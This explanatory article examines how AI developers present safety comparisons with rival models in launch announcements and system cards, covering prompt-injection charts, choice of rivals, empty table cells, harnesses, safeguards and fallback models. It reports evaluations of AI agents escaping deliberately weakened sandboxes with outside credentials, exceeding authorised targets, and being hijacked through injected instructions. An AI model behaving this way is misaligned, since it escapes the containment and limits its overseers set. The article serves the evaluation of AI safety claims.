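# Safety charts that name rival models in AI launch announcements

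## What these charts are and which developers publish them

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes test results with it. Some of these concern safety: how easily an attacker can turn the model against its user, and how often the model refuses requests, states falsehoods or acts against instructions. Some developers chart their own scores beside those of competitors. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's announcement of 24 November 2025, includes such a chart. Anthropic uses it to claim that no other frontier model, from any company, resists prompt injection as well as Opus 4.5 does. "Frontier" here means most capable, so the claim covers every developer's most capable models, including any that the chart omits.

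Companies that use AI agents have reason to read such charts closely. The technology news site VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by spring 2026, and called these documents a buyer's only first-party evidence. It found no industry standard for the measurement. Each developer chooses its own test, unit and comparison, and the comparison determines what a score can be evidence for.

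### Terms

A launch post is a developer's announcement on the day it releases a model. The system card is the longer technical and safety report published with it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 is 244 pages long. Some developers divide this material differently. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, describes its defences against prompt injection in the documentation for a separate set of security tools. A named-rival chart is a chart or table anywhere in these launch materials that shows the new model's scores beside those of named models from other developers. The models and versions it includes are its line-up.

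Prompt injection is an attack on an AI agent, a model that reads material and takes actions on a user's behalf. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or the output of a software tool, and the agent may then leak records or take actions that its user never approved. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt meant to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model refuses a harmless request. A jailbreak score means little without a figure for over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

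A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true, but developers count different things as hallucinations. One evaluation in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for its flagship model, counts inaccurate statements that a model makes about its own capabilities, rather than errors about dates or court cases. "Misaligned behaviour" is defined even more loosely. Anthropic used the term for actions such as deception and cooperation with a user's misuse when evaluating its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI's main comparison for Astra covers unintended consequences in computer tasks that the company chose to provoke bad behaviour. Each company could therefore correctly report the lower rate under its own definition.

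The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and memory during a test. Safeguards are filters and monitors outside the model that block or reroute requests and actions, and they can greatly change a test result. VentureBeat, citing the system card, reports that when professional attackers tried to hijack Opus 4.8 in a web browser, 31.5% of their attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower figure applies to Anthropic's own browser and desktop products. Customers who use the model through the API, the interface for outside software, don't get that protection.

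When someone tests a competitor's model, the score under that model's name can include another model's answers, because some requests are rerouted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers with the older Opus 4.8 instead. Similarly, when OpenAI scored Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark, it used Claude Opus 5 as the fallback for requests that the provider refused.

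### Four forms of safety claim

The most informative charts give scores for named rival models. OpenAI's alignment table for Astra lists six tests but gives rival scores on only one, the computer-use test, where Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 appear beside Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the table names the versions, an outsider with access to them can repeat the comparison or look for a later test of the same models. The table also has a column for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it is blank. OpenAI's coding table gives more rival scores. It also lists six tests, with scores for at least one Claude model on all six and for Gemini on five.

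Developers also claim a lead over rivals they do not name. In the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 obtained the best result "yet seen" on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. The sentence does not name the other models tested or give the margin, but Gray Swan is independent of Anthropic and could at least confirm the ranking. Anthropic made a vaguer claim of this kind about a capability when it launched Mythos 5.2, citing an unnamed security firm that reported that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried.

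Developers more often chart a new model's safety scores against those of their own earlier models. In the launch post for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic charted overall misaligned behaviour and compared the model only with other Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It did the same at the Mythos 5.2 launch with a test of sandbox escapes (a sandbox is a sealed-off environment meant to contain a program). Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

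Developers also use this form to report worse results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness against known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, down from 0.998 for the previous model. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as modestly weaker than Opus 4.6 in one respect, its tendency to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on its automated audit.

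Google's model card for Gemini 3 describes it, without numbers, as "our most secure model yet", with "increased resistance to prompt injections". VentureBeat quoted both phrases in an earlier comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google reported safety improvements relative to its previous models, but not absolute attack success rates, which measure how often attacks get through. A relative improvement doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. Halving the rate, for example, could mean a drop from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%.

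### Who publishes what

The table sorts launches between November 2025 and November 2026 by these forms. "Own models" means a comparison with the developer's earlier or sister models. "Unchecked" means the form of the claim is unconfirmed, so a developer with that entry may well have published a comparison.

| Launch | Prompt injection | Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination | Misaligned behaviour | Source |
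|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 (November 2025) | Words only | Unchecked | Unchecked | VentureBeat |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Lead over all rivals, with a chart; no rival named in the text | Unchecked | Suspected lead over all rivals, none named in the text | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | Own models, in words | Own models, in words | Own models | Anthropic |
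| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026) | Own models | Unchecked | Unchecked | VentureBeat |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) | Own models (browser test) | Unchecked | Unchecked | VentureBeat |
| Meta, Llama models with LlamaFirewall | Filters on against filters off | Unchecked | Unchecked | VentureBeat |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Unnamed rivals | Unchecked | Own models | Anthropic |
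| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | Own models | Own models (refusal of malicious requests) | Own models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | Unchecked | Hallucination: own models; jailbreaks: words only | Named rivals on one test, own models on others | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November 2026) | Unchecked | Own models (requests blocked by filters) | Own models (sandbox escapes) | Help Net Security |
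| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (10–18 November 2026) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max (16 November 2026) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November 2026) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | |
| xAI, Mistral and Meta's Muse models | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | |

The dates of the November 2026 launches come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for software developers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* each have a section headed "Safety and alignment". The paragraphs on the three Gemini models in Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) cover speed, reasoning and coding, and give no safety figure.

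Meta's entry fits none of the four forms. Meta tested LlamaFirewall, a set of filters that customers can put around a model, on a public benchmark called AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no defence and 1.75% of the time with two of the filters combined. These figures measure the effect of the filters, so a buyer can't use them to rank a Llama model against Claude or Gemini.

Among the launches whose form of comparison is confirmed, only OpenAI's Astra post compares safety scores with those of named rivals in its text. This is weak evidence of developers' general habits, because a 200-page system card can contain comparisons that neither its summary nor the launch post mentions. An "own models" entry for Anthropic therefore describes how the company presented a result, and the full card may still include a chart that names rivals.

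### Why the form matters

Comparing a new model with its predecessor helps customers who use the older model decide whether to upgrade, but it cannot show which developer's model is safer. Suppose one company cuts its attack success rate from 60% to 30% and another goes from 4% to 3% on the same test. The first company can report a much larger improvement at launch, even though attacks on its new model succeed ten times as often as attacks on the second company's.

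OpenAI's computer-use test has this problem in a milder form. GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst score of the five models, at about nine times Astra's rate, while the best Claude model scored about four times Astra's rate. Astra leads either way, but a chart with only OpenAI's models would have made the improvement look more than twice as large. Another test in the post includes no rival models. OpenAI based it on a real incident in which its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and measured how often a model with a hard or impossible task went beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Without a rival's score, readers can't tell whether zero is an achievement or whether other leading models would score zero too.

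A developer that compares only its own models may run a cleaner experiment, though the result cannot support a claim about the industry. It can run two of its own models with the same harness and the same safeguards, and it knows exactly which settings it used. It has much less control when it tests a competitor's model. For the computer-use comparison in the Astra post, OpenAI used one generic harness across the models and left out the extra protections that users of its own products normally get, but it acknowledges in a note that the providers' safeguards and computer tools still differ.

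OpenAI introduces Astra as the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world. A chart could support the claim about alignment only if it included every serious contender and its tests covered most of what people mean by alignment. The only rivals on OpenAI's chart are three Claude models, and OpenAI designed the test, which covers one kind of work. Beside the chart, OpenAI makes the narrower claim that Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes than the other frontier models it tested, and the scores support that for this test. OpenAI also reports in the same post that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which is a less favorable result. Anthropic was more careful in November 2025, when it called Opus 4.5 "we suspect, the best-aligned frontier model by any developer", though this more tentative claim was still about every developer's models.

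## Which rivals and which versions are shown

Safety charts in launch materials mostly show recent rivals. Anthropic's prompt-injection chart for Claude Opus 4.5 included a Google model that was six days old, and OpenAI's alignment table for GPT-6 Astra included a score for a Claude model that was two days old. Missing developers and scores are a larger gap than outdated versions. Neither comparison has a score for xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and OpenAI left most of the rival cells in its alignment table empty.

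The table lists the models in three charts. A model counts as newer if its developer released it after the version on the chart and before the launch.

| Launch and chart | Rivals with a score (release date, where confirmed) | Newer models from the same developers | Major developers without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025: prompt injection | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025); GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025) | Meta, xAI |
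| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026: prompt injection | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026); Muse Spark (April 2026, or 9 July if version 1.1); Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash (public by 16 June 2026); possibly Muse Spark 1.1 | xAI (absent from the text and caption) |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026: misaligned behaviour in computer use | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026); Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026); Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | None | Google, Meta, xAI |

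### Claude Opus 4.5

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) described each bar of the prompt-injection chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The five bars show three Claude models and two rivals, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. All five models ran in "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons before it answers.

Grok 4.1 is absent from the chart, although xAI announced it on 17 November, one day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, according to The AI Track's *xAI Launches Grok 4.1 Fast*. Limited access may be part of the reason. At first people could use Grok 4.1 only through xAI's websites and apps, and a benchmark that sends a model many attacks needs an API. VentureBeat (2025) reported that xAI added two "Fast" versions to its API on 19 November. That left five days before the Opus 4.5 launch, compared with six for Gemini 3 Pro, so lack of time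 is a weak explanation unless the testers had early access to Google's model. Lack of time also can't explain why the chart has no older Grok model.

Leaving Grok out probably didn't make Anthropic look much better. Microsoft ran its own safety evaluations on Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning and found it less safe than the other models it had evaluated and offered through Azure Direct, part of its cloud service, with a higher risk of successful jailbreaks in particular. This evidence is indirect, since Microsoft used different tests and a version of Grok that doesn't reason before answering, but it gives no reason to think Grok would have beaten Opus 4.5. The omission matters more for Anthropic's claim to lead the whole industry, because the chart compares Opus 4.5 with models from only two other developers.

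OpenAI's entry was slightly out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), dated 19 November, introduces that model as the company's new frontier model for coding agents. Willison named it, along with Gemini 3, as one of the models that had challenged Anthropic's lead in coding. Lack of access is a good explanation here, because an outside tester would have struggled to run the model through the same benchmark as the others. When OpenAI announced Codex-Max, it offered the model in its own coding product, Codex, and described API access as "coming soon". GitHub (2025) added it to the Copilot coding assistant only on 4 December, ten days after Anthropic's launch.

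Anthropic also compared Opus 4.5 with other developers' models using Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour and further models score the transcripts. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi doubted several of Gemini 3 Pro's results on the resulting chart, so this comparison also included the newest Google model. The models that did the probing and scoring were older and included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic explained in a footnote that these were the most recent models in each family it had substantially validated for those roles.

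That footnote gives a rule for choosing graders, but in the text around the two charts, Anthropic gives no rule for choosing rivals. It comes closest when it says that Opus 4.5 did better on prompt injection than "its most capable competitors". If Anthropic chose rivals by capability, it left out xAI because it judged that Grok 4.1 wasn't capable enough, and readers would need to know how it reached that judgement.

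### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's July 2026 launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, does not include these rivals, and its alignment section names only Anthropic's own models. The comparison with other developers is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which uses a prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan, two government institutes and other model developers.

OpenAI has four models in this comparison, the older GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), while Google and Meta have one each. Sol, the most capable of the three versions, was still current, and OpenAI used it as Astra's predecessor in its own tables six weeks later. Including Terra and Luna helps customers choose among OpenAI's products but doesn't broaden the comparison's coverage of the industry.

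Meta's entry is ambiguous because Anthropic calls it "Muse Spark" without a version number. The original model dates from April, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) is dated 9 July, 15 days before the Opus 5 launch. Anthropic reports that it evaluated other developers' models on their publicly available endpoints, the addresses to which outside software sends requests. According to Willison (2026), version 1.1 was the first Spark model with an API. These facts suggest, but don't confirm, that Anthropic tested 1.1. Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs to know which version to use.

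Anthropic's card shows Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Google had a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), a roundup of public leaderboards, listed the newer model by 16 June, more than five weeks before the launch. The older model may have been a reasonable choice despite its lower version number, because the two were nearly tied on that leaderboard, with 1505 points for 3.1 Pro and 1504 for 3.5 Flash. The more serious problem is that the Gemini 3.1 Pro result isn't directly comparable with the others, as Anthropic's caption warns, because that model had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

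Grok is missing again from the text and the caption, and the explanations for leaving it out are weaker this time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July. That was 16 days before Opus 5 and one day before Muse Spark 1.1. If Anthropic had time to test the new Muse Spark, it presumably had time to test Grok. Musk had called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", and his company published a chart on which it beat Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. The company also sold it mainly for coding and agentic work, where prompt injection is a practical danger. Anthropic's comparison would not help a customer choosing between Grok 4.5 and Opus 5 for such work.

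### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's choice of Claude models was up to date. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was two days old when OpenAI launched Astra. The computer-use safety test is OpenAI's own, so the company could not have copied the results from Anthropic's published figures. It must have run the test on Fable 5.1 within those two days, unless it had access to the model before release.

The line-up covers other developers poorly. Google's only entry is the blank column for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out on 2 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported OpenAI's claim that Astra outperforms every rival, including Google's Gemini. Nothing in the alignment table could support that claim for safety.

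The post has no columns for Meta or xAI, though both had models on the market. According to Vellum, a software company that reviewed the launch, Meta had reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 on the coding test DeepSWE earlier the same week, compared with 74.1% for Astra in OpenAI's table. The gap is small and each developer reported its own figure, so the scores don't establish which model is better at coding, but they make it hard to argue that Meta was too far behind to include.

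### Empty cells in OpenAI's tables

OpenAI presents its Astra results in nine tables, each with the same four columns for rival models. The table below shows how many cells in those columns contain a score.

| Subject | Tests | Rival cells | Cells with a score | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| Academic | 4 | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
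| Professional work | 7 | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| Computer use | 3 | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Science and health | 4 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Alignment | 6 | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| Long context | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

OpenAI filled half of the rival cells outside the alignment table (68 of 136). In the alignment table it filled 3 of 24, all in the row for the computer-use test. The other five rows, including the one for hallucination, have no rival scores. The column headings list the newest Claude and Gemini models, but a reader still can't compare Astra with a rival on most of the tests.

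The raw count makes the table look somewhat worse than it is. Two of the five empty rows involve Auto-review, a safeguard in Codex that can deny an agent's actions. One repeats the computer-use test with Auto-review on, and the other appears to measure whether a model tries to get around a denial. Anthropic and Google don't sell their models with OpenAI's safeguard, so scores for those models would be of limited use. Without those two rows, OpenAI filled 3 of 16 cells.

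The contrast with coding also arises partly because OpenAI rarely gives rival scores on internal tests. It labels four of the six alignment tests "internal", whereas five of the six coding tests are benchmarks with names and scores that circulate outside OpenAI. OpenAI filled 3 of the 16 rival cells (19%) for the four internal alignment tests. It filled 4 of 20 (20%) for the post's five other internal tests, which cover design, data science, database migration, medicinal chemistry and recent software vulnerabilities. The count therefore gives little reason to think that OpenAI was more secretive about alignment than about its other private tests.

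This doesn't help a buyer much. The alignment tests are OpenAI's own, so a score that OpenAI leaves out may never appear. If an outside group had published the tests, others could have supplied the missing scores.

### Reasons a rival may have no score

Fable 5.1's recent release explains some of its missing scores. On ten tests across the post, OpenAI gives a score for Fable 5, Opus 5 or both but none for Fable 5.1, which had been released two days earlier. Timing may also explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash, released one day earlier, has no score on any internal test. But it can't explain the five alignment rows where the older Claude models also have no scores, because Opus 5 had been available for six weeks and Fable 5 for longer.

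Refusals are the only reason OpenAI gives for a blank. In a footnote, it explains that it left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life-science and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions. That is a fair reason to omit a capability score, since a model that refuses a chemistry question may still know the answer. But it explains only six of the twelve blanks on those tests. OpenAI gives no reason for the other six, which are for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

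On a safety test, a refusal can be the safe outcome, but it can also make a good score meaningless. Two alignment rows use versions of ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. If Anthropic's filters blocked the task at the start, Claude would never have a chance to go beyond its authorised target, and a perfect score would not measure its restraint. OpenAI could reasonably have left the cells blank for this reason, but it doesn't say that it did. It avoided the problem on the ordinary ExploitGym test by filling the Fable columns with scores from Claude Mythos, which it describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

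Technical access may explain why Gemini's entry for the computer-use test is blank. OpenAI based the harness on tools available through its own API and Anthropic's, and a Google model might have needed extra work. This doesn't explain Claude's blank entries, since OpenAI clearly had access to Claude.

A provider's contract terms might also restrict how competitors test its models or publish the results. OpenAI mentions no such terms in its notes. Whatever Anthropic's terms were, they didn't stop OpenAI from publishing Claude scores in eight of the nine tables, including poor safety scores. Anthropic likewise published poor scores for models from OpenAI and Meta. Contract terms could still help explain why xAI appears in neither company's comparison, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

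The remaining possibility is that a developer runs the tests and publishes only the results it likes. OpenAI's tables are some evidence against a crude version of this, since they show Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score from an independent firm, and all three Claude models ahead of Astra on an academic test called Humanity's Last Exam. But a company gains little by hiding scores that readers can find elsewhere. The post also gives seven rival scores on OpenAI's internal tests, which nobody outside can check, and Astra beats all seven. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would a model that is better at the kinds of work its developer chose to measure, and the post gives no way to distinguish the two.

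The concern is also stronger for some blanks than for others. Astra scored 0% on two of the empty rows and 100% on a third, all perfect scores, so the worst result OpenAI could have hidden there is a tie, though a tie would still have undercut the claim that Astra is the world's most aligned model. The blank on the hallucination test most needs an explanation, because Astra's rate was 4.2% and a rival could have done better. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, since a model is unlikely to refuse questions about its own capabilities. Perhaps OpenAI wrote the questions around features of its own products and the test doesn't transfer to Claude, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

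### What a dash means

A dash means that OpenAI published no score for that model on that test. It doesn't show that the rival failed or refused, or that OpenAI lacked access to it. For example, OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a dash on one of the alignment tests and on Humanity's Last Exam, though OpenAI could have run both at any time.

A reader also can't treat a dash as a win for the new model. OpenAI's narrower claim about the computer-use test covers only the models OpenAI tested, and Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 outperformed all non-Claude models on its benchmark covers only the models Anthropic ran.

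Readers are less likely to notice a missing column than a missing score marked with a dash. OpenAI's table has a dash for Gemini's alignment score, but readers have to remember that Grok and Muse Spark exist to see that they are missing too. In the text around these charts, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains how it decided which developers to include. Such an explanation could be as short as OpenAI's one-sentence footnote about refusals.

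## How the rival models were run

A developer that wants a rival's model on its chart can copy a published score or run the test itself. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own results or public leaderboards, though it ran some tests itself. Copying rarely works for safety scores, because companies publish their results in different forms. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on the prompt-injection tests Agent JSK and PlugInject, but didn't show how attack success rates changed with repeated attempts. Anthropic's charts show that change, so OpenAI's figures would not fit on them.

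Whoever tests a rival's model decides how to access it, how much it may reason, which harness it runs in and whether the provider's safeguards stay on. The tester also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

### How settings change a score

The access route can determine which model answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's filters screened every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Through the API, the same prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback. A jailbreak test run through the API without the fallback would therefore credit Fable 5 with a refusal, while the same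 test run in an app would score Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's. A tester who used the Claude Code app could easily miss the switch, because the app recorded it in a separate log entry rather than in the answer.

The choice of reasoning level can also help a model on one test and hurt it on another. In Anthropic's July 2026 tests, letting Opus 4.8 reason before it acted cut the success rate of prompt injections in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in web browsing from 17.8% to 31.5%.

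Testers can also get this setting wrong. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" when the models were reasoning. The API's default behaviour had changed. In the corrected computer-use results, the attack success rate for Opus 5 without thinking was 3.57%, up from 0.39% in July. The September runs also included answers from fallback models, so the correction may not explain the whole rise. Gray Swan missed the API change even though it had helped build one of Anthropic's main safety benchmarks, so a competitor could make the same mistake.

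OpenAI's coding results show how a system prompt can complicate a comparison. On the FrontierCode benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions similar to those in its Codex product, such as avoiding unnecessary test files and following the conventions of the existing code. OpenAI writes that it did not optimise the prompt for the test. It attaches its note about the prompt only to Astra's scores, so a reader can't tell whether the Claude models received similar help. System prompts affect safety scores too. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on its claude.ai website than through the API with no system prompt.

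The harness can affect a score more than the differences between rival models do. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with an enhanced harness and 66% with the standard one. OpenAI used its own harness for the higher score. It says the harness changes two settings to reflect real-world use more closely, and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. A limit on the number of turns can also halve a score. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on a test of recent software vulnerabilities because of a 300-turn limit, and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI knew its own model well enough to notice the problem, but it might not notice when a limit holds back a competitor's model.

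### Anthropic's comparison for Claude Opus 5

In its prompt-injection comparison for Opus 5, Anthropic tested the Claude models "without additional safeguards" and the rivals on their public endpoints, which "may or may not include" safeguards. All the models used extended thinking, but Anthropic doesn't state how much reasoning each could use.

If the rivals had safeguards, the comparison was probably unfair to Claude. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time against a rival model without safeguards, and its provider's filter stops half of the attacks that would have succeeded. The chart would show 15% for the rival, while Claude's bar would still show the rate for a model without safeguards. The chart would therefore understate Claude's lead over the rival model. If the rivals had no safeguards, the conditions were equal in this respect. Either way, the difference in safeguards is unlikely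 to have given Opus 5 a false lead, which makes its first place more credible.

A safeguard can occasionally make a model easier to attack, for example by sending requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's filters later had this effect on Fable 5.1 in one test. But the best rival's attack success rate was more than eight times that of Opus 5. If the two models were in fact equally resistant, the rival's endpoint would have had to raise the attack success rate more than eightfold.

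Readers have less reason to trust the order of the rivals. Meta's endpoint may have had a filter when OpenAI's had none, or the reverse, so the gap between Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol could come from the models or from the filters. The source of the gap matters little to a customer who will use the same endpoint, because they get the same protection either way. It matters more to a researcher who wants to repeat the test, since a provider can change its filters without changing the model's name.

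By September, Anthropic had changed the conditions for its own models. The system card for Fable 5.1 includes another chart that names rivals, among them Gemini 3.7 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Gray Swan ran the tests, using a newer version of the same benchmark. This time the newest Claude models ran with their standard blocking filters on, because Anthropic had begun to require this in external tests, but without the filters designed to catch prompt injection. Anthropic writes that "it is our understanding" that the rivals again ran on public endpoints, which suggests that it relied on Gray Swan for this.

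Gray Swan also tested Qwen 3.8 on fewer scenarios, leaving out those in which a model operates a graphical desktop. Those scenarios produced most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1. If Qwen 3.8 has the same weakness, its score makes it look safer than the full test would.

### OpenAI's comparison for GPT-6 Astra

For its computer-use safety test, OpenAI tried to give every model the same conditions by running them all in one generic harness. It turned off two protections its products normally use, Auto-review and a policy that makes the agent ask for confirmation. OpenAI calls the result "a fair comparison", despite the remaining differences in the providers' safeguards and tools. It adds in a footnote that Codex's more complex setup can produce different error rates, and that Codex users never work without confirmations.

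A common harness is clearly better for comparing how the models behave. If each model ran in its developer's own product, a low rate of bad outcomes might be due to the product's frequent requests for confirmation rather than to the model. A common harness also suits a company that plans to put a model into its own software, where neither developer's product protections would apply.

A generic harness can also put a model at a disadvantage, because the model may work best with the tools and instructions its developer designed for it. OpenAI wrote the harness for this comparison and was also one of the competitors. It reduced the problem by using each provider's native tools, but the launch post doesn't include the harness, so readers can't check whether the remaining parts suit Astra better than Claude.

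Product protections can also shrink the differences between models measured in a common harness. On OpenAI's test, Sol's rate of bad outcomes was about nine times Astra's without Auto-review and a little more than twice Astra's with it. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, prompt injections succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded against either model, so this test would give a buyer of the protected browser product no reason to prefer one model to the other.

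OpenAI's choice suits a claim about models but would not support a claim that Codex is safer than Claude Code. To compare the products, OpenAI would also need to run each model with its developer's protections, but it published results with and without Auto-review only for its own two models.

OpenAI also states that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons. On a coding test, the maximum is each model's best result. On the computer-use safety test, a lower score is better, so the maximum, read literally, would be each model's worst result. OpenAI probably means the best result there too, but it doesn't say so.

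If it does mean the best result, Astra's safety and coding scores may come from different effort settings, so a customer who chooses the setting that gives the best code may not get the safest behaviour. Taking the best result can also favour whichever model is tested at more settings. Scores vary by chance, so the best of five will tend to look better than the best of two, even for equally good models. OpenAI doesn't state how many settings it tried for each rival.

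### Scores from a stand-in model

OpenAI used Claude Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, in place of Claude Fable on two capability tests, ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro (in its computer-use table). The substitution makes sense for measuring what the underlying model can do, but most customers can't buy Mythos.

Safeguards can noticeably change a capability score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. OpenAI's table shows 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on that test, so its Fable 5.1 column contains results from both configurations.

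Published scores for the older Fable 5 also differ. TechSpot, which took its figures from Anthropic, gives 42% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. OpenAI gives 44.5% and 21.4%, about three points higher on the first test and three points lower on the second. The two sets agree exactly for Fable 5.1, perhaps because OpenAI copied Anthropic's results for the new model but used another source or its own runs for the older one. Since scores for the same model can differ by about three points, gaps of that size between rivals on a chart may also come from settings or chance.

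A stand-in could make a rival model look safer or less safe than it is on a safety chart. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on about 720 simulated scenarios with most of their normal filters in place. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to help with forbidden cyberattacks, because it lacked the filters for them. Fable 5.1 had a slightly worse overall score for misaligned behaviour, because its filters sometimes passed the conversation to a less aligned model. In June, Anthropic had treated the previous pair as interchangeable when it reported agentic safety results for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5". That is reasonable for tests without safeguards, but not for tests of the products people use.

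### Scores that include a fallback model's answers

The fallback that Anthropic's support site describes for users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can also happen during a test. Anthropic reports that in the September prompt-injection benchmark, Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 at an overall rate of 23%. The rate was about 50% in coding scenarios and less than 10% in the others. The older Fable 5 had an overall fallback rate of 60%.

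The resulting score measures a combination of Fable 5.1, the filters that decide when to replace it, and Opus 4.8. This is useful to customers, who use the same combination, but less useful for judging whether Fable 5.1 itself resists prompt injection better than a rival model.

Anthropic argues that the fallback did not affect robustness on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled (0.06%) and 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled (0.07%). There were too few successes to show that the models are equally robust, since one more against Opus 4.8 would have doubled its rate. The models also faced different scenarios. Opus 4.8 handled mainly coding, where attacks rarely succeeded, while Fable 5.1 handled most of the desktop scenarios, where they succeeded more often. Still, the fallback had little effect on Fable 5.1's overall score, because only five attacks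 succeeded in total.

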